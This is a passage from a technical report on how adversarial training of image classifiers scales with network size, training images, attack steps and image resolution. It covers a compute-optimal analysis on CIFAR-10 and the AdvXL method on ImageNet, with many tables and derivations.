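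| ConvNeXt-T, new stem | Singh and colleagues | 28.6 | 4.6 | 50 | 2 | 47.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S, new stem | Singh and colleagues | 50.3 | 8.8 | 50 | 2 | 52.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, new stem | Singh and colleagues | 88.8 | 16.0 | 50 | 2 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T, new stem | Singh and colleagues | 28.6 | 4.6 | 300 | 2 | 49.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, new stem | Singh and colleagues | 88.8 | 16.0 | 250 | 2 | 56.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 88.6 | 15.4 | 300 | 3 | 55.8 |
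| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 87.7 | 15.5 | 300 | 3 | 56.2 |

Increasing model size improves robustness a lot when the recipe stays the same. XCiT gained 5.8 points with four times the compute per image, and ConvNeXt with the new stem gained 6.9 points with 3.5 times. Most of ConvNeXt's gain came from the first doubling, from T to S. A ViT with the new stem went from 44.0% to 52.6% with a similar increase in compute.

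For ConvNeXt-T, enlarging the network also used compute much better than training it longer. Training for six times as many epochs added 2.0 points, whereas moving to ConvNeXt-S added 4.9 points for 1.9 times the compute (own arithmetic). Going from two attack steps to three added less than either change. It took 29% more compute (own arithmetic) and added 0.7 points for the 300-epoch ConvNeXt-T and 0.14 for the 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B.

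The effect of architecture depends heavily on the training recipe. In Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal's runs, ConvNeXt-T beat ViT-S by 6.5 points at nearly equal FLOPs. When Singh and colleagues trained both for 300 epochs, the gap was 4.6 points with the usual stems and 1.4 with the new ones. The two networks that Liu and colleagues trained at the larger size differ by only 0.3 points. A poor choice of architecture can therefore cancel the gain from a fourfold increase in size, but a good recipe recovers much of the difference.

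### Pre-trained weights, augmentation and longer training

Singh and colleagues changed their recipe one element at a time, which shows where the two small networks' gains came from. Each number is the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, with the changes above it already made.

| Change | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy: random weights, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% |
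| New stem | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| Start from weights trained on clean images | +4.6 | +9.9 |
| Heavy augmentation | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| Final accuracy | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Both networks gained more than 12 points with almost no increase in size, but the order of the changes matters. Heavy augmentation (here including CutMix and mixup) made a ConvNeXt fail to train from random weights, so the 5.3 points it added depend on starting from pre-trained weights. It gave the ViT no gain at 50 epochs, but may have contributed to the gain from longer training.

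The pre-trained weights came from the same ImageNet images, so they add no new data. Singh and colleagues found no further benefit from starting with weights trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. Liu and colleagues report that pre-training on larger datasets speeds up adversarial training, but they compared it with starting from random weights, so the two findings are compatible.

Singh and colleagues leave out the compute used for pre-training when they compare training requirements. Their ConvNeXt-T with the usual stem reached 46.5% after 50 epochs of two-step training, or 350 forward-pass equivalents for each image in the training set. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal needed 550 to reach 44.4%. The ConvNeXt-T therefore takes less compute if the clean weights are free to download. With the new stem, the network was three points more robust, but it first needed 100 epochs of ordinary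 training, or another 300 passes, which brought its total to 650 (own arithmetic), more than the 550 used by Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal.

### Whether extra parameters need extra images

A larger network can be more robust even without more training images, despite its greater capacity to memorise them. The ImageNet networks gained from size without any new images, and so did WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The table shows the results of the same 7.4-fold increase in compute per image with different amounts of added data. Robust accuracy is in per cent under AutoAttack or a similar mixture of attacks.

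| Images added to CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 57.2 | 2.8 |
| 500,000 from the web | 62.8 | 65.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 million generated, 400 epochs | 63.4 | 65.5 | 2.2 |
| 20 or 50 million generated, 2,000 or more epochs | 67.3 | 70.7 | 3.4 |

The first row combines a result from Rebuffi and colleagues with one from the 2020 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, who also supply the second row. The last two rows are from Wang and colleagues. In the last row, the larger network had 50 million generated images and the smaller one had 20 million. The gains range from 2.2 to 3.4 points, but that variation is too small to show a trend when the training recipes differ so much. The results also don't show the gain disappearing when images are scarce, at least with early stopping.

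On CIFAR-10, generated images are still the better first use of compute. Adding a million of them helped the smaller network about three times as much as switching to the larger one, which takes 7.4 times the compute. The case for a larger network is strongest once new images stop helping the smaller one. Finding the best ratio of parameters to images requires runs that vary both, like those Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit their scaling laws.

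## The compute-optimal split between model size and training images

With the attack fixed at ten steps, a training budget determines the product of model size N and samples seen D, so doubling the network's size halves the number of images it can train on. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the best split on CIFAR-10 by training networks of many sizes on generated datasets of many sizes, then fitting formulas to the test losses. They adapted this method from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that, as the budget increases, the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens grow at about the same rate.

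### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million parameters. Their images came from EDM, with five different numbers of sampling steps; from PFGM++, a related generator; and from DG, which uses a second network to correct a diffusion model's samples.

| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Unique images (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
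| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 |
| DG | 20 | 1.65 | 100 |

The networks trained on 5, 10 or 30 million images from a single generator, and on 70 or 100 million when the generator had supplied that many. All runs used TRADES with β = 5 and went through almost every image only once. A preliminary search set the learning rate and batch size for each dataset size. Without this search, a badly chosen learning rate in the long runs could have made extra images seem less useful than they were.

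The quantity they fitted is the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test set under a 40-step PGD attack. It combines clean and robust performance, so the split that minimises it need not be exactly the one that maximises robust accuracy. The two are closely related, though. Across the runs on DG images, a straight line predicts accuracy under the 40-step attack from the loss L with an R² of 0.98:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

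A reduction of 0.01 in the loss is therefore worth about 0.75 percentage points.

### Reading the split from training curves

The simplest of their three methods, Approach 1, uses no formula for the loss. For each amount of compute, it finds the lowest loss that any run had reached and records that run's N and D. Straight-line fits to the logarithms then give two exponents:

$$N^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,a}, \qquad D^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,b}$$

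Better images shift the compute-optimal split toward using more of them. With the worst images (FID 35.54), the exponent for model size, a, was 0.73 and the exponent for the number of images, b, was 0.27. With PFGM++ images (FID 1.76), they were 0.56 and 0.43. For a tenfold larger budget, the optimum is therefore a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images with the worst images, compared with 3.6 and 2.7 times with PFGM++ images (own arithmetic).

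Approach 1 needs a separate fit for each generator and can't predict results for images better than any yet made. It may also be biased towards large networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the same bias in an influential 2020 language-model study to its use of results from early in training, before the models had converged. The curves here also include networks partway through training, before the learning rate has finished falling, but it is unclear how much this affects the exponents.

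### A formula for the loss

Approach 2 takes the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and lets two of its constants depend on FID. Bartoldson and colleagues define quality as 1/FID, which allows a slightly simpler form than the one they print:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E', \qquad B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. E′ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of that quality, and which implies a ceiling on robust accuracy. (Here β and ε are fitted exponents, not the TRADES weight and the perturbation radius.) The fitted values are

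$$A = 6.69,\quad B = 9.89,\quad E = 0.48,\quad \alpha = 0.24,\quad \beta = 0.23,\quad \epsilon = 0.16,\quad \zeta = -0.28$$

Bartoldson and colleagues found them by using L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise the error in the logarithm of the loss. They measured this error with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outlying runs. Because L-BFGS can stop at a poor solution, they started it from a grid of initial values. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this procedure as still widely used for language models.

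Bartoldson and colleagues excluded several groups of runs from the fit. They left out the runs with the worst images, at FID 35.54, because the formula fitted poorly when it included them. They held out the runs at FID 14.26 and 1.76 to check predictions for unseen generators. They also dropped runs that combined fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10, because small networks trained on large, high-quality datasets had higher losses than the formula allows.

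Because ε is positive, poor images raise the irreducible loss. Moving from FID 1.65 to 6.79 raises E′ from 0.561 to 0.667 (own arithmetic), and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can recover the difference. Because ζ is negative, poor images also shrink the part of the loss that depends on D, which leaves less to gain from adding images. B′ falls from 7.53 to 5.57 between the same two generators. Going from 100 to 200 million images lowers the predicted loss by 0.016 at FID 1.65 and by 0.012 at FID 6.79.

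The formula fails on small datasets. Below about 330,000 images, the smaller B′ outweighs the larger E′, so the formula predicts a lower loss with the worse images (this report's calculation). Every run in the study used at least five million images.

### Deriving the best split

Write P for the product ND that a budget allows. Under the shortcut for ten-step TRADES, P = FLOPs/7822. Substituting D = P/N leaves a function of N alone:

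$$L(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha} + B'\,P^{-\beta}\,N^{\beta} + E'$$

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second rises because fewer images fit in the budget. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

$$\alpha A\,N^{-\alpha} = \beta B'\,P^{-\beta}N^{\beta} = \beta B'\,D^{-\beta}$$

At the best split, then, a 1% increase in N lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D. Solving for N and D gives

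$$N^* = G\,P^{a},\qquad D^* = \frac{P^{b}}{G},\qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta},\quad b=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The exponents a and b depend only on α and β. Because α and β are nearly equal, a and b are both close to one half, and N and D should grow at almost the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same result for language models, where α and β are also nearly equal, so the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with the budget. With the constants above, a budget 1,000 times larger raises the best ratio of images to parameters by only 16% (own arithmetic).

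### The earlier record's budget

The record run by Wang and colleagues had 267 million parameters and 100 million samples, so P = 2.67 × 10¹⁶. For DG images, with an FID of 1.65, the calculation goes as follows (own arithmetic from the published constants):

- B′ = 9.89 × 2.65^(−0.28) = 7.53
- G = (0.24 × 6.69 / (0.23 × 7.53))^(1/0.47) = 0.852
- a = 0.23/0.47 = 0.489
- N* = 0.852 × (2.67 × 10¹⁶)^0.489 = 93 million parameters
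- D* = 2.67 × 10¹⁶ / 93 million = 287 million images

The best network is about a third the size of the record-holder and trains on nearly three times as many images. This works out to about three images per parameter, compared with fewer than 0.4 for the record-holder.

Being this far from the optimum reduces accuracy surprisingly little. The table applies the formula to the same budget at several model sizes, and the last column converts the difference in loss to percentage points of accuracy under 40-step PGD. All the calculations are this report's own.

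| Parameters (millions) | Images (millions) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited images | Total loss | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,335 | 0.118 | 0.060 | 0.739 | 0.8 |
| 47 | 574 | 0.097 | 0.073 | 0.730 | 0.2 |
| 79 | 338 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.728 | 0.0 |
| 93 | 287 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.728 | – |
| 122 | 219 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.729 | 0.0 |
| 178 | 150 | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.730 | 0.1 |
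| 267 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.733 | 0.4 |
| 316 | 84 | 0.061 | 0.113 | 0.735 | 0.5 |

Near the optimum, changing the network size has little effect on accuracy because the change in the number of training images offsets it. Any network between half and twice the best size comes within 0.2 points of the best accuracy, and repeated runs of the same recipe vary by about as much.

Because the optimum is flat, the figure of 93 million is also less meaningful than it looks. With α and β rounded to two decimals, the best size could be anywhere from 68 to 127 million parameters (own arithmetic, with the other constants held fixed). Bartoldson and colleagues describe their 79-million-parameter network as exactly optimal for this budget, presumably because they used unrounded values. They report a = 0.48 for Approach 2, while the rounded constants give 0.49. An α just under 0.245 would explain both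 the 0.48 and the 79 million, since it gives a = 0.484 and a best size of about 80 million.

A more serious concern is that the recommended run lies outside the data used for the fit. It has fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10, a combination the fit excludes. It also uses nearly three times as many images as the largest dataset in the fit. Bartoldson and colleagues refitted the formula with the excluded runs and got similar constants, which put the optimum at 88 million parameters and 302 million images (own arithmetic). But small networks still underfit large datasets by more than the formula predicts, so the optimal network may be somewhat larger than either estimate.

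### How image quality changes the split

Since B′ appears in G, the best split depends on the generator. At the same budget of P = 2.67 × 10¹⁶, the formula gives (own arithmetic):

| FID | E′ | B′ | Best N (millions) | Best D (millions) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect images) | 0.480 | 9.89 | 52 | 513 | 0.672 |
| 1.65 | 0.561 | 7.53 | 93 | 287 | 0.728 |
| 2.48 | 0.586 | 6.98 | 109 | 244 | 0.747 |
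| 6.79 | 0.667 | 5.57 | 177 | 151 | 0.810 |
| 14.26 | 0.742 | 4.61 | 264 | 101 | 0.873 |

For a fixed compute budget, lower-quality training images favour a larger network trained on fewer images. The record run's split would have been almost optimal for images with an FID of about 14, but its images had a much better FID of 1.82, so its network was too large and was trained on too few images.

Image quality affects the loss much more than the split does. Doubling EDM's sampling steps from ten to 20 lowers the best predicted loss at this budget from 0.747 to 0.732. Matching that gain by training longer on the ten-step images would take about 2.2 times the compute (own arithmetic). The predicted effect of FID roughly matches experiment. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million samples, the formula gives a difference of 0.8 points between ten and 20 steps, and Wang and colleagues measured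 0.5 with some real images in each batch.

Approach 2 handles quality rather crudely, because the exponents a and b stay the same for every FID. Approach 1 had found that they change. Approach 3 allows for this by putting a limit on how much any number of poor images can teach:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E + \epsilon\,\log(1+\text{FID})$$

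The fitted constants are A = 6.0, B = 7000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04. As D grows, B/D approaches zero but the quality term stays the same, so the middle part of the loss levels off at (Q·FID)^κ. The two terms in the bracket are equal at about 300,000 images for an FID of 35.54, 28 million for 6.79 and 1.3 billion for 1.65 (own arithmetic, and rough because Q has only one significant digit). Even the smallest dataset, at five million images, was far beyond that point for the worst generator, which would explain why Approach 1 recommended spending most of the extra compute on a larger network for that generator.

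This formula fits the runs from all seven generators. It has no closed-form solution for the best split, so Bartoldson and colleagues computed it numerically. At low budgets, the best split increases N and D at similar rates. At high budgets, it puts most new compute into the network because training on more images brings little further improvement. At the record's budget and an FID of 1.65, the published constants give 88 million parameters and about 305 million images (own arithmetic), nearly the same split as Approach 2 gives.

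| Method | Images | a (model size) | b (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | FID 35.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Approach 1 | FID 1.76 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Approach 2 | Any FID | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Approach 3 | FID above 0 | Rises with budget | Falls with budget |
| Approach 3 | FID 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The comparison has no error bars, and experience with language models suggests they would be wide. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only about 0.001 wide for their exponent a. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reanalysed the fit and argued that this interval was implausibly narrow. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published figure and found an interval about 0.045 wide, with the central value still near 0.50. The gap between 0.47 and 0.50 would be well within an uncertainty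 of that size, but not the gap between 0.56 and 0.73.

Different methods can also give different best sizes for the same budget. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that, for one budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' work gives a best size of 40 billion parameters with one method and dataset and 73 billion with another. For adversarial training, all three approaches indicate that the earlier record-setting network was too large for its budget, and this conclusion is more reliable than any particular size estimate.

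### Testing the predictions

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained five more networks whose sizes fell between those recommended by at least two approaches. For most of these runs, they mixed one real CIFAR-10 image with every seven generated ones to improve the data further.

The 79-million-parameter network was trained with almost the same compute as the previous record holder and reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the earlier model's 70.69%. It also needs about 70% less compute per prediction. At that training budget, accuracy fell as the networks got larger, as the formula predicts.

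Another run matched the earlier record's robustness with 20% less training compute. The sizes listed in the paper suggest that it trained a network of 122 million parameters on 175 million samples (own inference). The formula gives a loss of 0.733 for that combination, the same as for the record's 267 million parameters and 100 million samples. The optimal split would have reached that loss with 23% less compute (own arithmetic), so the measured saving is close to the maximum the formula predicts.

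The largest run, with 366 million parameters, reached 73.71%. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks it first on CIFAR-10. The second-ranked entry, a version of the same network modified after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack designed to get around the modification reduced that to 73.10%.

The run trained only on generated images used 300 million images and reached 71.7%. It probably used the 316-million-parameter network, because the other four network sizes pair naturally with the other four dataset sizes.

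The next table compares these results with Approach 2's predictions. The predictions use an FID of 1.65 and the fitted line for accuracy, minus one point because AutoAttack is stronger than 40-step PGD (own arithmetic). The dataset size in the second row and the network size in the third are inferred.

| Run | Parameters (millions) | Samples (millions) | Real images in training | Predicted, % | Measured, % |
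|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | 267 | 100 | Yes | 69.8 | 70.69 |
| Smaller network, same budget | 79 | 349 | Yes | 70.2 | 71.59 |
| Generated images only | 316 | 300 | No | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| Largest run | 366 | 500 | Yes | 72.6 | 73.71 |

The prediction is almost exact for the run without real images and about a point too low for the others. The formula comes from runs on generated images, so mixing in real ones may still add about a point even with the best generators, but one run of uncertain size is weak evidence for that.

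The formula attributes only 0.4 of the 0.9-point gain over the earlier record to the better split. Some of the rest may come from the training images, which Bartoldson and colleagues drew from three generators instead of one, and from their use of 2,048 images per batch, compared with 1,024 for Wang and colleagues' record. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on a smaller network, that change in batch size added 0.2 points. Peng and colleagues had also already beaten the earlier record, reaching 71.07% in 2023 with a modified WideResNet. That reduces the lead of Bartoldson and colleagues' smaller network to half a point.

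The largest run did not follow Approach 2 closely. For its budget, the formula recommends about 239 million parameters and 767 million images (own arithmetic). The chosen split needs far fewer images, and its predicted accuracy is within 0.1 points of the recommended split's. When predicted accuracy varies this little, it makes sense to choose the split based on a practical constraint such as the supply of images.

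### If the budget has to cover the images

The derivation treats generated images as free. Generating one with 20 sampling steps takes roughly 9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs on the earlier estimate, about as much as training a 115-million-parameter network on it (own arithmetic). If every image is new and the budget has to pay for it, the constraint becomes

$$\text{FLOPs} = D\,(7822\,N + 9\times10^{11})$$

Generating each image takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the network, so counting that compute favours a larger network and fewer images. At the earlier record's budget, the best split moves from 93 million parameters and 287 million images to about 197 million parameters and 86 million images. If the estimate of generation compute is off by up to a factor of two, the best network size could be anywhere between about 155 and 260 million parameters.

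Reusing generated images reduces the effect. If the network sees each image three times, which did not measurably hurt the WideResNet-28-10, the best size is about 138 million parameters (own estimate, treating repeats as equal to new images). The advice to train a much smaller network on many more images is therefore strongest for people who can download the images or share them between many runs. Someone who has to generate them for a single run should stay closer to Wang and colleagues' split.

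### Training a smaller network for longer

The compute-optimal split accounts only for the training budget. A classifier that will make billions of predictions also uses compute after training, so its owner may prefer a network smaller than N*, trained for longer to compensate. Language-model developers do this routinely. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models trained on far more than the optimal 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained, so that they are small and take little compute to run.

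Suppose the network has ω_N times the optimal number of parameters. Setting its predicted loss equal to the optimal loss gives ω_D, the multiple of D* that it has to train on. Bartoldson and colleagues' expression contains N*, D* and B′, but at the optimum the ratio of the two loss terms is always β/α, so it simplifies to

$$\omega_D = \left(1 - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(\omega_N^{-\alpha}-1\right)\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

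The extra training compute is ω_N × ω_D − 1. Neither the budget nor the FID appears in the formula, so one table covers every case (own arithmetic):

| Size relative to the optimum | Images relative to the optimum | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 3/4 | 1.4 | 2% |
| 1/2 | 2.3 | 14% |
| 1/3 | 4.4 | 47% |
| 1/4 | 7.9 | 97% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network takes about 10% more training compute. The published constants give 14%, and rounding in the exponents doesn't explain the difference. Either way, a modest increase in training compute halves the compute needed for every later prediction. Shrinking the network further soon takes much more training compute, and below about 5% of the optimal size no number of images would be enough. The lower rows are probably optimistic, since the smallest networks did worse on large datasets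 than the formula predicts.

At the earlier record's budget, the optimal network has 93 million parameters and uses about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per prediction. A network half that size uses half as many FLOPs per prediction but needs an extra 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs of training. It recovers that extra compute after about 2.2 billion predictions, or 1.6 billion if the overhead is 10% (own arithmetic). A research model will never make that many predictions, but a filter on a large image-hosting site might make them quickly. Memory limits or a need for fast responses could justify the smaller network much sooner.

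The half-size network has to be trained on about 657 million images instead of 287 million. If the extra 370 million all had to be new, generating them would take about 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than one and a half times the original training budget. Including those FLOPs, halving the network would save compute overall only after about 27 billion predictions (own estimate).

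## When a weaker attack and a larger run win

The compute-optimal split between network size and images assumes ten attack steps. With fewer steps, the same compute could train a larger network on more images. Training on smaller copies of the images would also free compute. Either change helps only if the larger run adds more robustness than the weaker attack or smaller images lose. The largest experiments on this question use ImageNet, where the usual radius of 4/255 is half that of CIFAR-10 and short attacks are less likely to fail.

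### Small images and one attack step first

AdvXL, the method in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), trains a vision transformer in two stages. The model first trains for a long time on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, with one attack step, then briefly on 224 × 224 images, with three steps.

With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the smaller image has 49 patches instead of 196, which cuts the compute per forward pass to about a quarter. Using one attack step instead of three cuts the passes per image from nine to five under the plain loss. An image in the first stage therefore takes about a seventh of the compute of one in the final stage (own arithmetic).

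Wang, Li and colleagues tested these choices on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer, using 200 epochs for the first stage and 20 for the final one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack. The compute column shows the total for both stages relative to the default recipe, which is set to 1. These compute figures are our own calculation, based on 2K + 3 passes per image.

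| First-stage image width | First-stage steps | Final-stage steps | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 75.0 | 50.6 |
| 112 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| 112 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 112 | 2 | 3 | 1.23 | 72.1 | 52.6 |
| 112 | 3 | 3 | 1.47 | 71.8 | 52.5 |
| 96 | 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 70.0 | 49.9 |
| 160 | 1 | 3 | 1.60 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| 224 | 1 | 3 | 2.74 | 75.5 | 54.5 |

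Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage takes 47% more compute and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points, while robust accuracy stays at 52.5%. In the final stage, the same change takes 23% more compute and lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points but raises robust accuracy by 1.9. Nearly all of that gain comes from the second step.

This extends the CIFAR-10 finding that FGSM is good enough for the first 20 of 120 epochs. Here, a one-step attack is good enough for about nine tenths of the training images. No run used three steps first and one step last, so the test can't show whether the strong attack has to come at the end.

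Extra compute in the first stage is better used for larger images than for a stronger attack with more steps. Using 224-pixel images throughout adds 2.0 points for 2.7 times the compute, and 160-pixel images add 1.4 points for 1.6 times. The 160-pixel run with one first-stage step takes about 10% more compute than the 112-pixel run with three, and it is 1.4 points more robust.

Shrinking an image also works better than dropping parts of it. Wang, Li and colleagues tried dropping 75% of the patches, which saves as much compute as shrinking the image to 112 pixels. Robust accuracy was 46.5% when they dropped patches at random and 49.3% when they kept one connected block. They suggest that shrinking loses the least information.

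### What the final stage contributes

Without the final stage, the 112-pixel network reached 39.3% robust accuracy. A final stage raised this to 50.6% with one attack step and to 52.5% with three. Of the roughly 13 points gained with three steps, more than 11 came from further training on full-size images and about two from the stronger attack (own arithmetic).

The final stage takes about 40% of the compute in the default recipe, although it processes only a tenth as many images as the first stage. Wang, Li and colleagues report that using that compute to lengthen the first stage instead gave significantly worse results. Their figures support this, since a network trained only on 160-pixel images took about 19% more compute than the default recipe but reached 43.2%, more than nine points lower (own arithmetic).

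These equal-budget results are stronger evidence about ending with full-size images than about attack strength, because the final stage changes both the image size and the number of steps.

### The scaling table as a budget experiment

Wang, Li and colleagues then trained larger transformers, ViT-L and ViT-H, on more data from three datasets. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images, including the usual ImageNet set. LAION-400M has 400 million captioned web images, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion.

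Web images have no class labels, so training on them uses CLIP, a system that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. A frozen CLIP text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the transformer learns to match each attacked image to its own caption among those in the batch. The size of the text encoder barely affects robust accuracy, which is between 62.2% and 62.3% for three sizes.

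Every run in the table ends with 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels and three attack steps. One unit of compute is 10¹⁹ FLOPs by the paper's count.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | First-stage samples (millions) | First-stage image width | First-stage steps | Compute units | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 | 112 | 1 | 0.5 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | None | 256 | 112 | 1 | 1.7 | 54.7 |
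| ViT-H | None | 256 | 112 | 2 | 5.7 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 | 112 | 1 | 1.7 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 112 | 1 | 3.4 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 84 | 2 | 8.1 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2,560 | 112 | 1 | 8.8 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5,120 | 84 | 2 | 38.6 | 68.2 |

The two smaller ViT-H runs use the same number of attack steps, and the second reaches 5.6 points higher robust accuracy with 42% more compute. But the second run also uses a different dataset, three times as many samples and smaller images, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

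The January 2024 preprint of *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* gives misleading figures for this pair. It lists the second ViT-H run with one first-stage step and 6.3 units, which would make it look as if a weaker attack had won at nearly the same budget. The published CVPR version lists two steps and 8.1 units. UCSC-VLAA's 2024 code repository for the paper also gives two first-stage steps for both of the models it releases.

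The ViT-L runs allow cleaner comparisons. Adding ImageNet-21K without changing the number of samples raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points at the same compute. Tripling the first-stage samples then added another 2.2 points but doubled the compute. On ImageNet alone, extending the ViT-L schedule had brought diminishing gains, which is consistent with the pattern seen when images were repeated on CIFAR-10.

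ViT-H was only 0.2 points better than ViT-L on ImageNet, though it took more than three times the compute. With ImageNet-21K, it was 2.2 points better. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that a larger network needs a larger training set to be useful. The comparison of WideResNets on CIFAR-10 showed no such trend, but those networks were much smaller.

The ViT-L run at 3.4 units is the closest example in the table of a weaker attack winning. It beats the first ViT-H run by 3.4 points with 40% less compute. It used one attack step in the first stage instead of two, but it also had a smaller network, ten times as many distinct images and a longer schedule. A second step in the first stage brought no benefit in the ablation, so the extra images and longer schedule probably explain most of the difference.

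The paper's compute totals also favour short attacks slightly. They are consistent with counting K + 1 forward passes per image for a K-step attack, so a one-step attack takes half the compute of a three-step attack. Counting 2K + 3 passes raises that to 56%. The ViT-L run with LAION-400M took 9% more compute than the ViT-H run with ImageNet-21K by the paper's count, and about 17% more by the 2K + 3 count (own arithmetic).

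### A record with twelve times the compute

The largest AdvXL model, ViT-g, has about one billion parameters. It was trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels with two attack steps, then on 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Its accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack was 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model, Liu and colleagues' Swin-L.

ViT-g used 63.4 units of compute, about 12 times as much as Swin-L's 5.3, so it did not win at an equal budget. (The preprint gives a ratio of 15 because it lists a lower figure for Swin-L.) If operations and passes are counted as they were for CIFAR-10, the ViT-g run used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly twice as many as the largest run by Bartoldson and colleagues (own arithmetic).

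AdvXL has mainly made very large runs feasible, and at smaller budgets it has no clear advantage over ordinary training. The ViT-H run with ImageNet-21K used 1.5 times the compute of Swin-L and reached 60.5% robust accuracy, less than a point higher. That lead is doubtful because the ViT-H figure comes from a 20-step PGD attack and the Swin-L figure from AutoAttack, which is usually harder to resist.

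Most of that saving comes from small images. Reducing image size from 224 to 84 pixels divides the first-stage compute per image by about seven, while reducing the attack from three steps to two divides it by only 1.3 (own arithmetic). Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would take about 20 times the compute. That estimate is consistent with full-size images of 336 pixels. At 224 pixels with three steps, the factor would be about nine (own arithmetic).

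Small images also restrict the choice of network. Swin groups patches into windows of 7 × 7, but a 112-pixel image leaves a grid of only 3 × 3 in the last stage, so Wang, Li and colleagues could not train Swin effectively without changing its design. ConvNeXt does work, and it beat the transformer by 1.7 points on ImageNet at the smaller size but lost by 3.7 points at the larger size with LAION-400M.

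### Later runs on image–text models

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) apply a similar schedule to CLIP itself. They train the image encoder of a ViT-H-sized CLIP model from scratch on DataComp-1B in three stages. The compute shares below are this report's own calculations and cover only the image encoder.

| Stage | Image width | Attack steps | Radius | Samples (millions) | Share of compute |
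|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5,120 | 54% |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 | 28% |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 | 19% |

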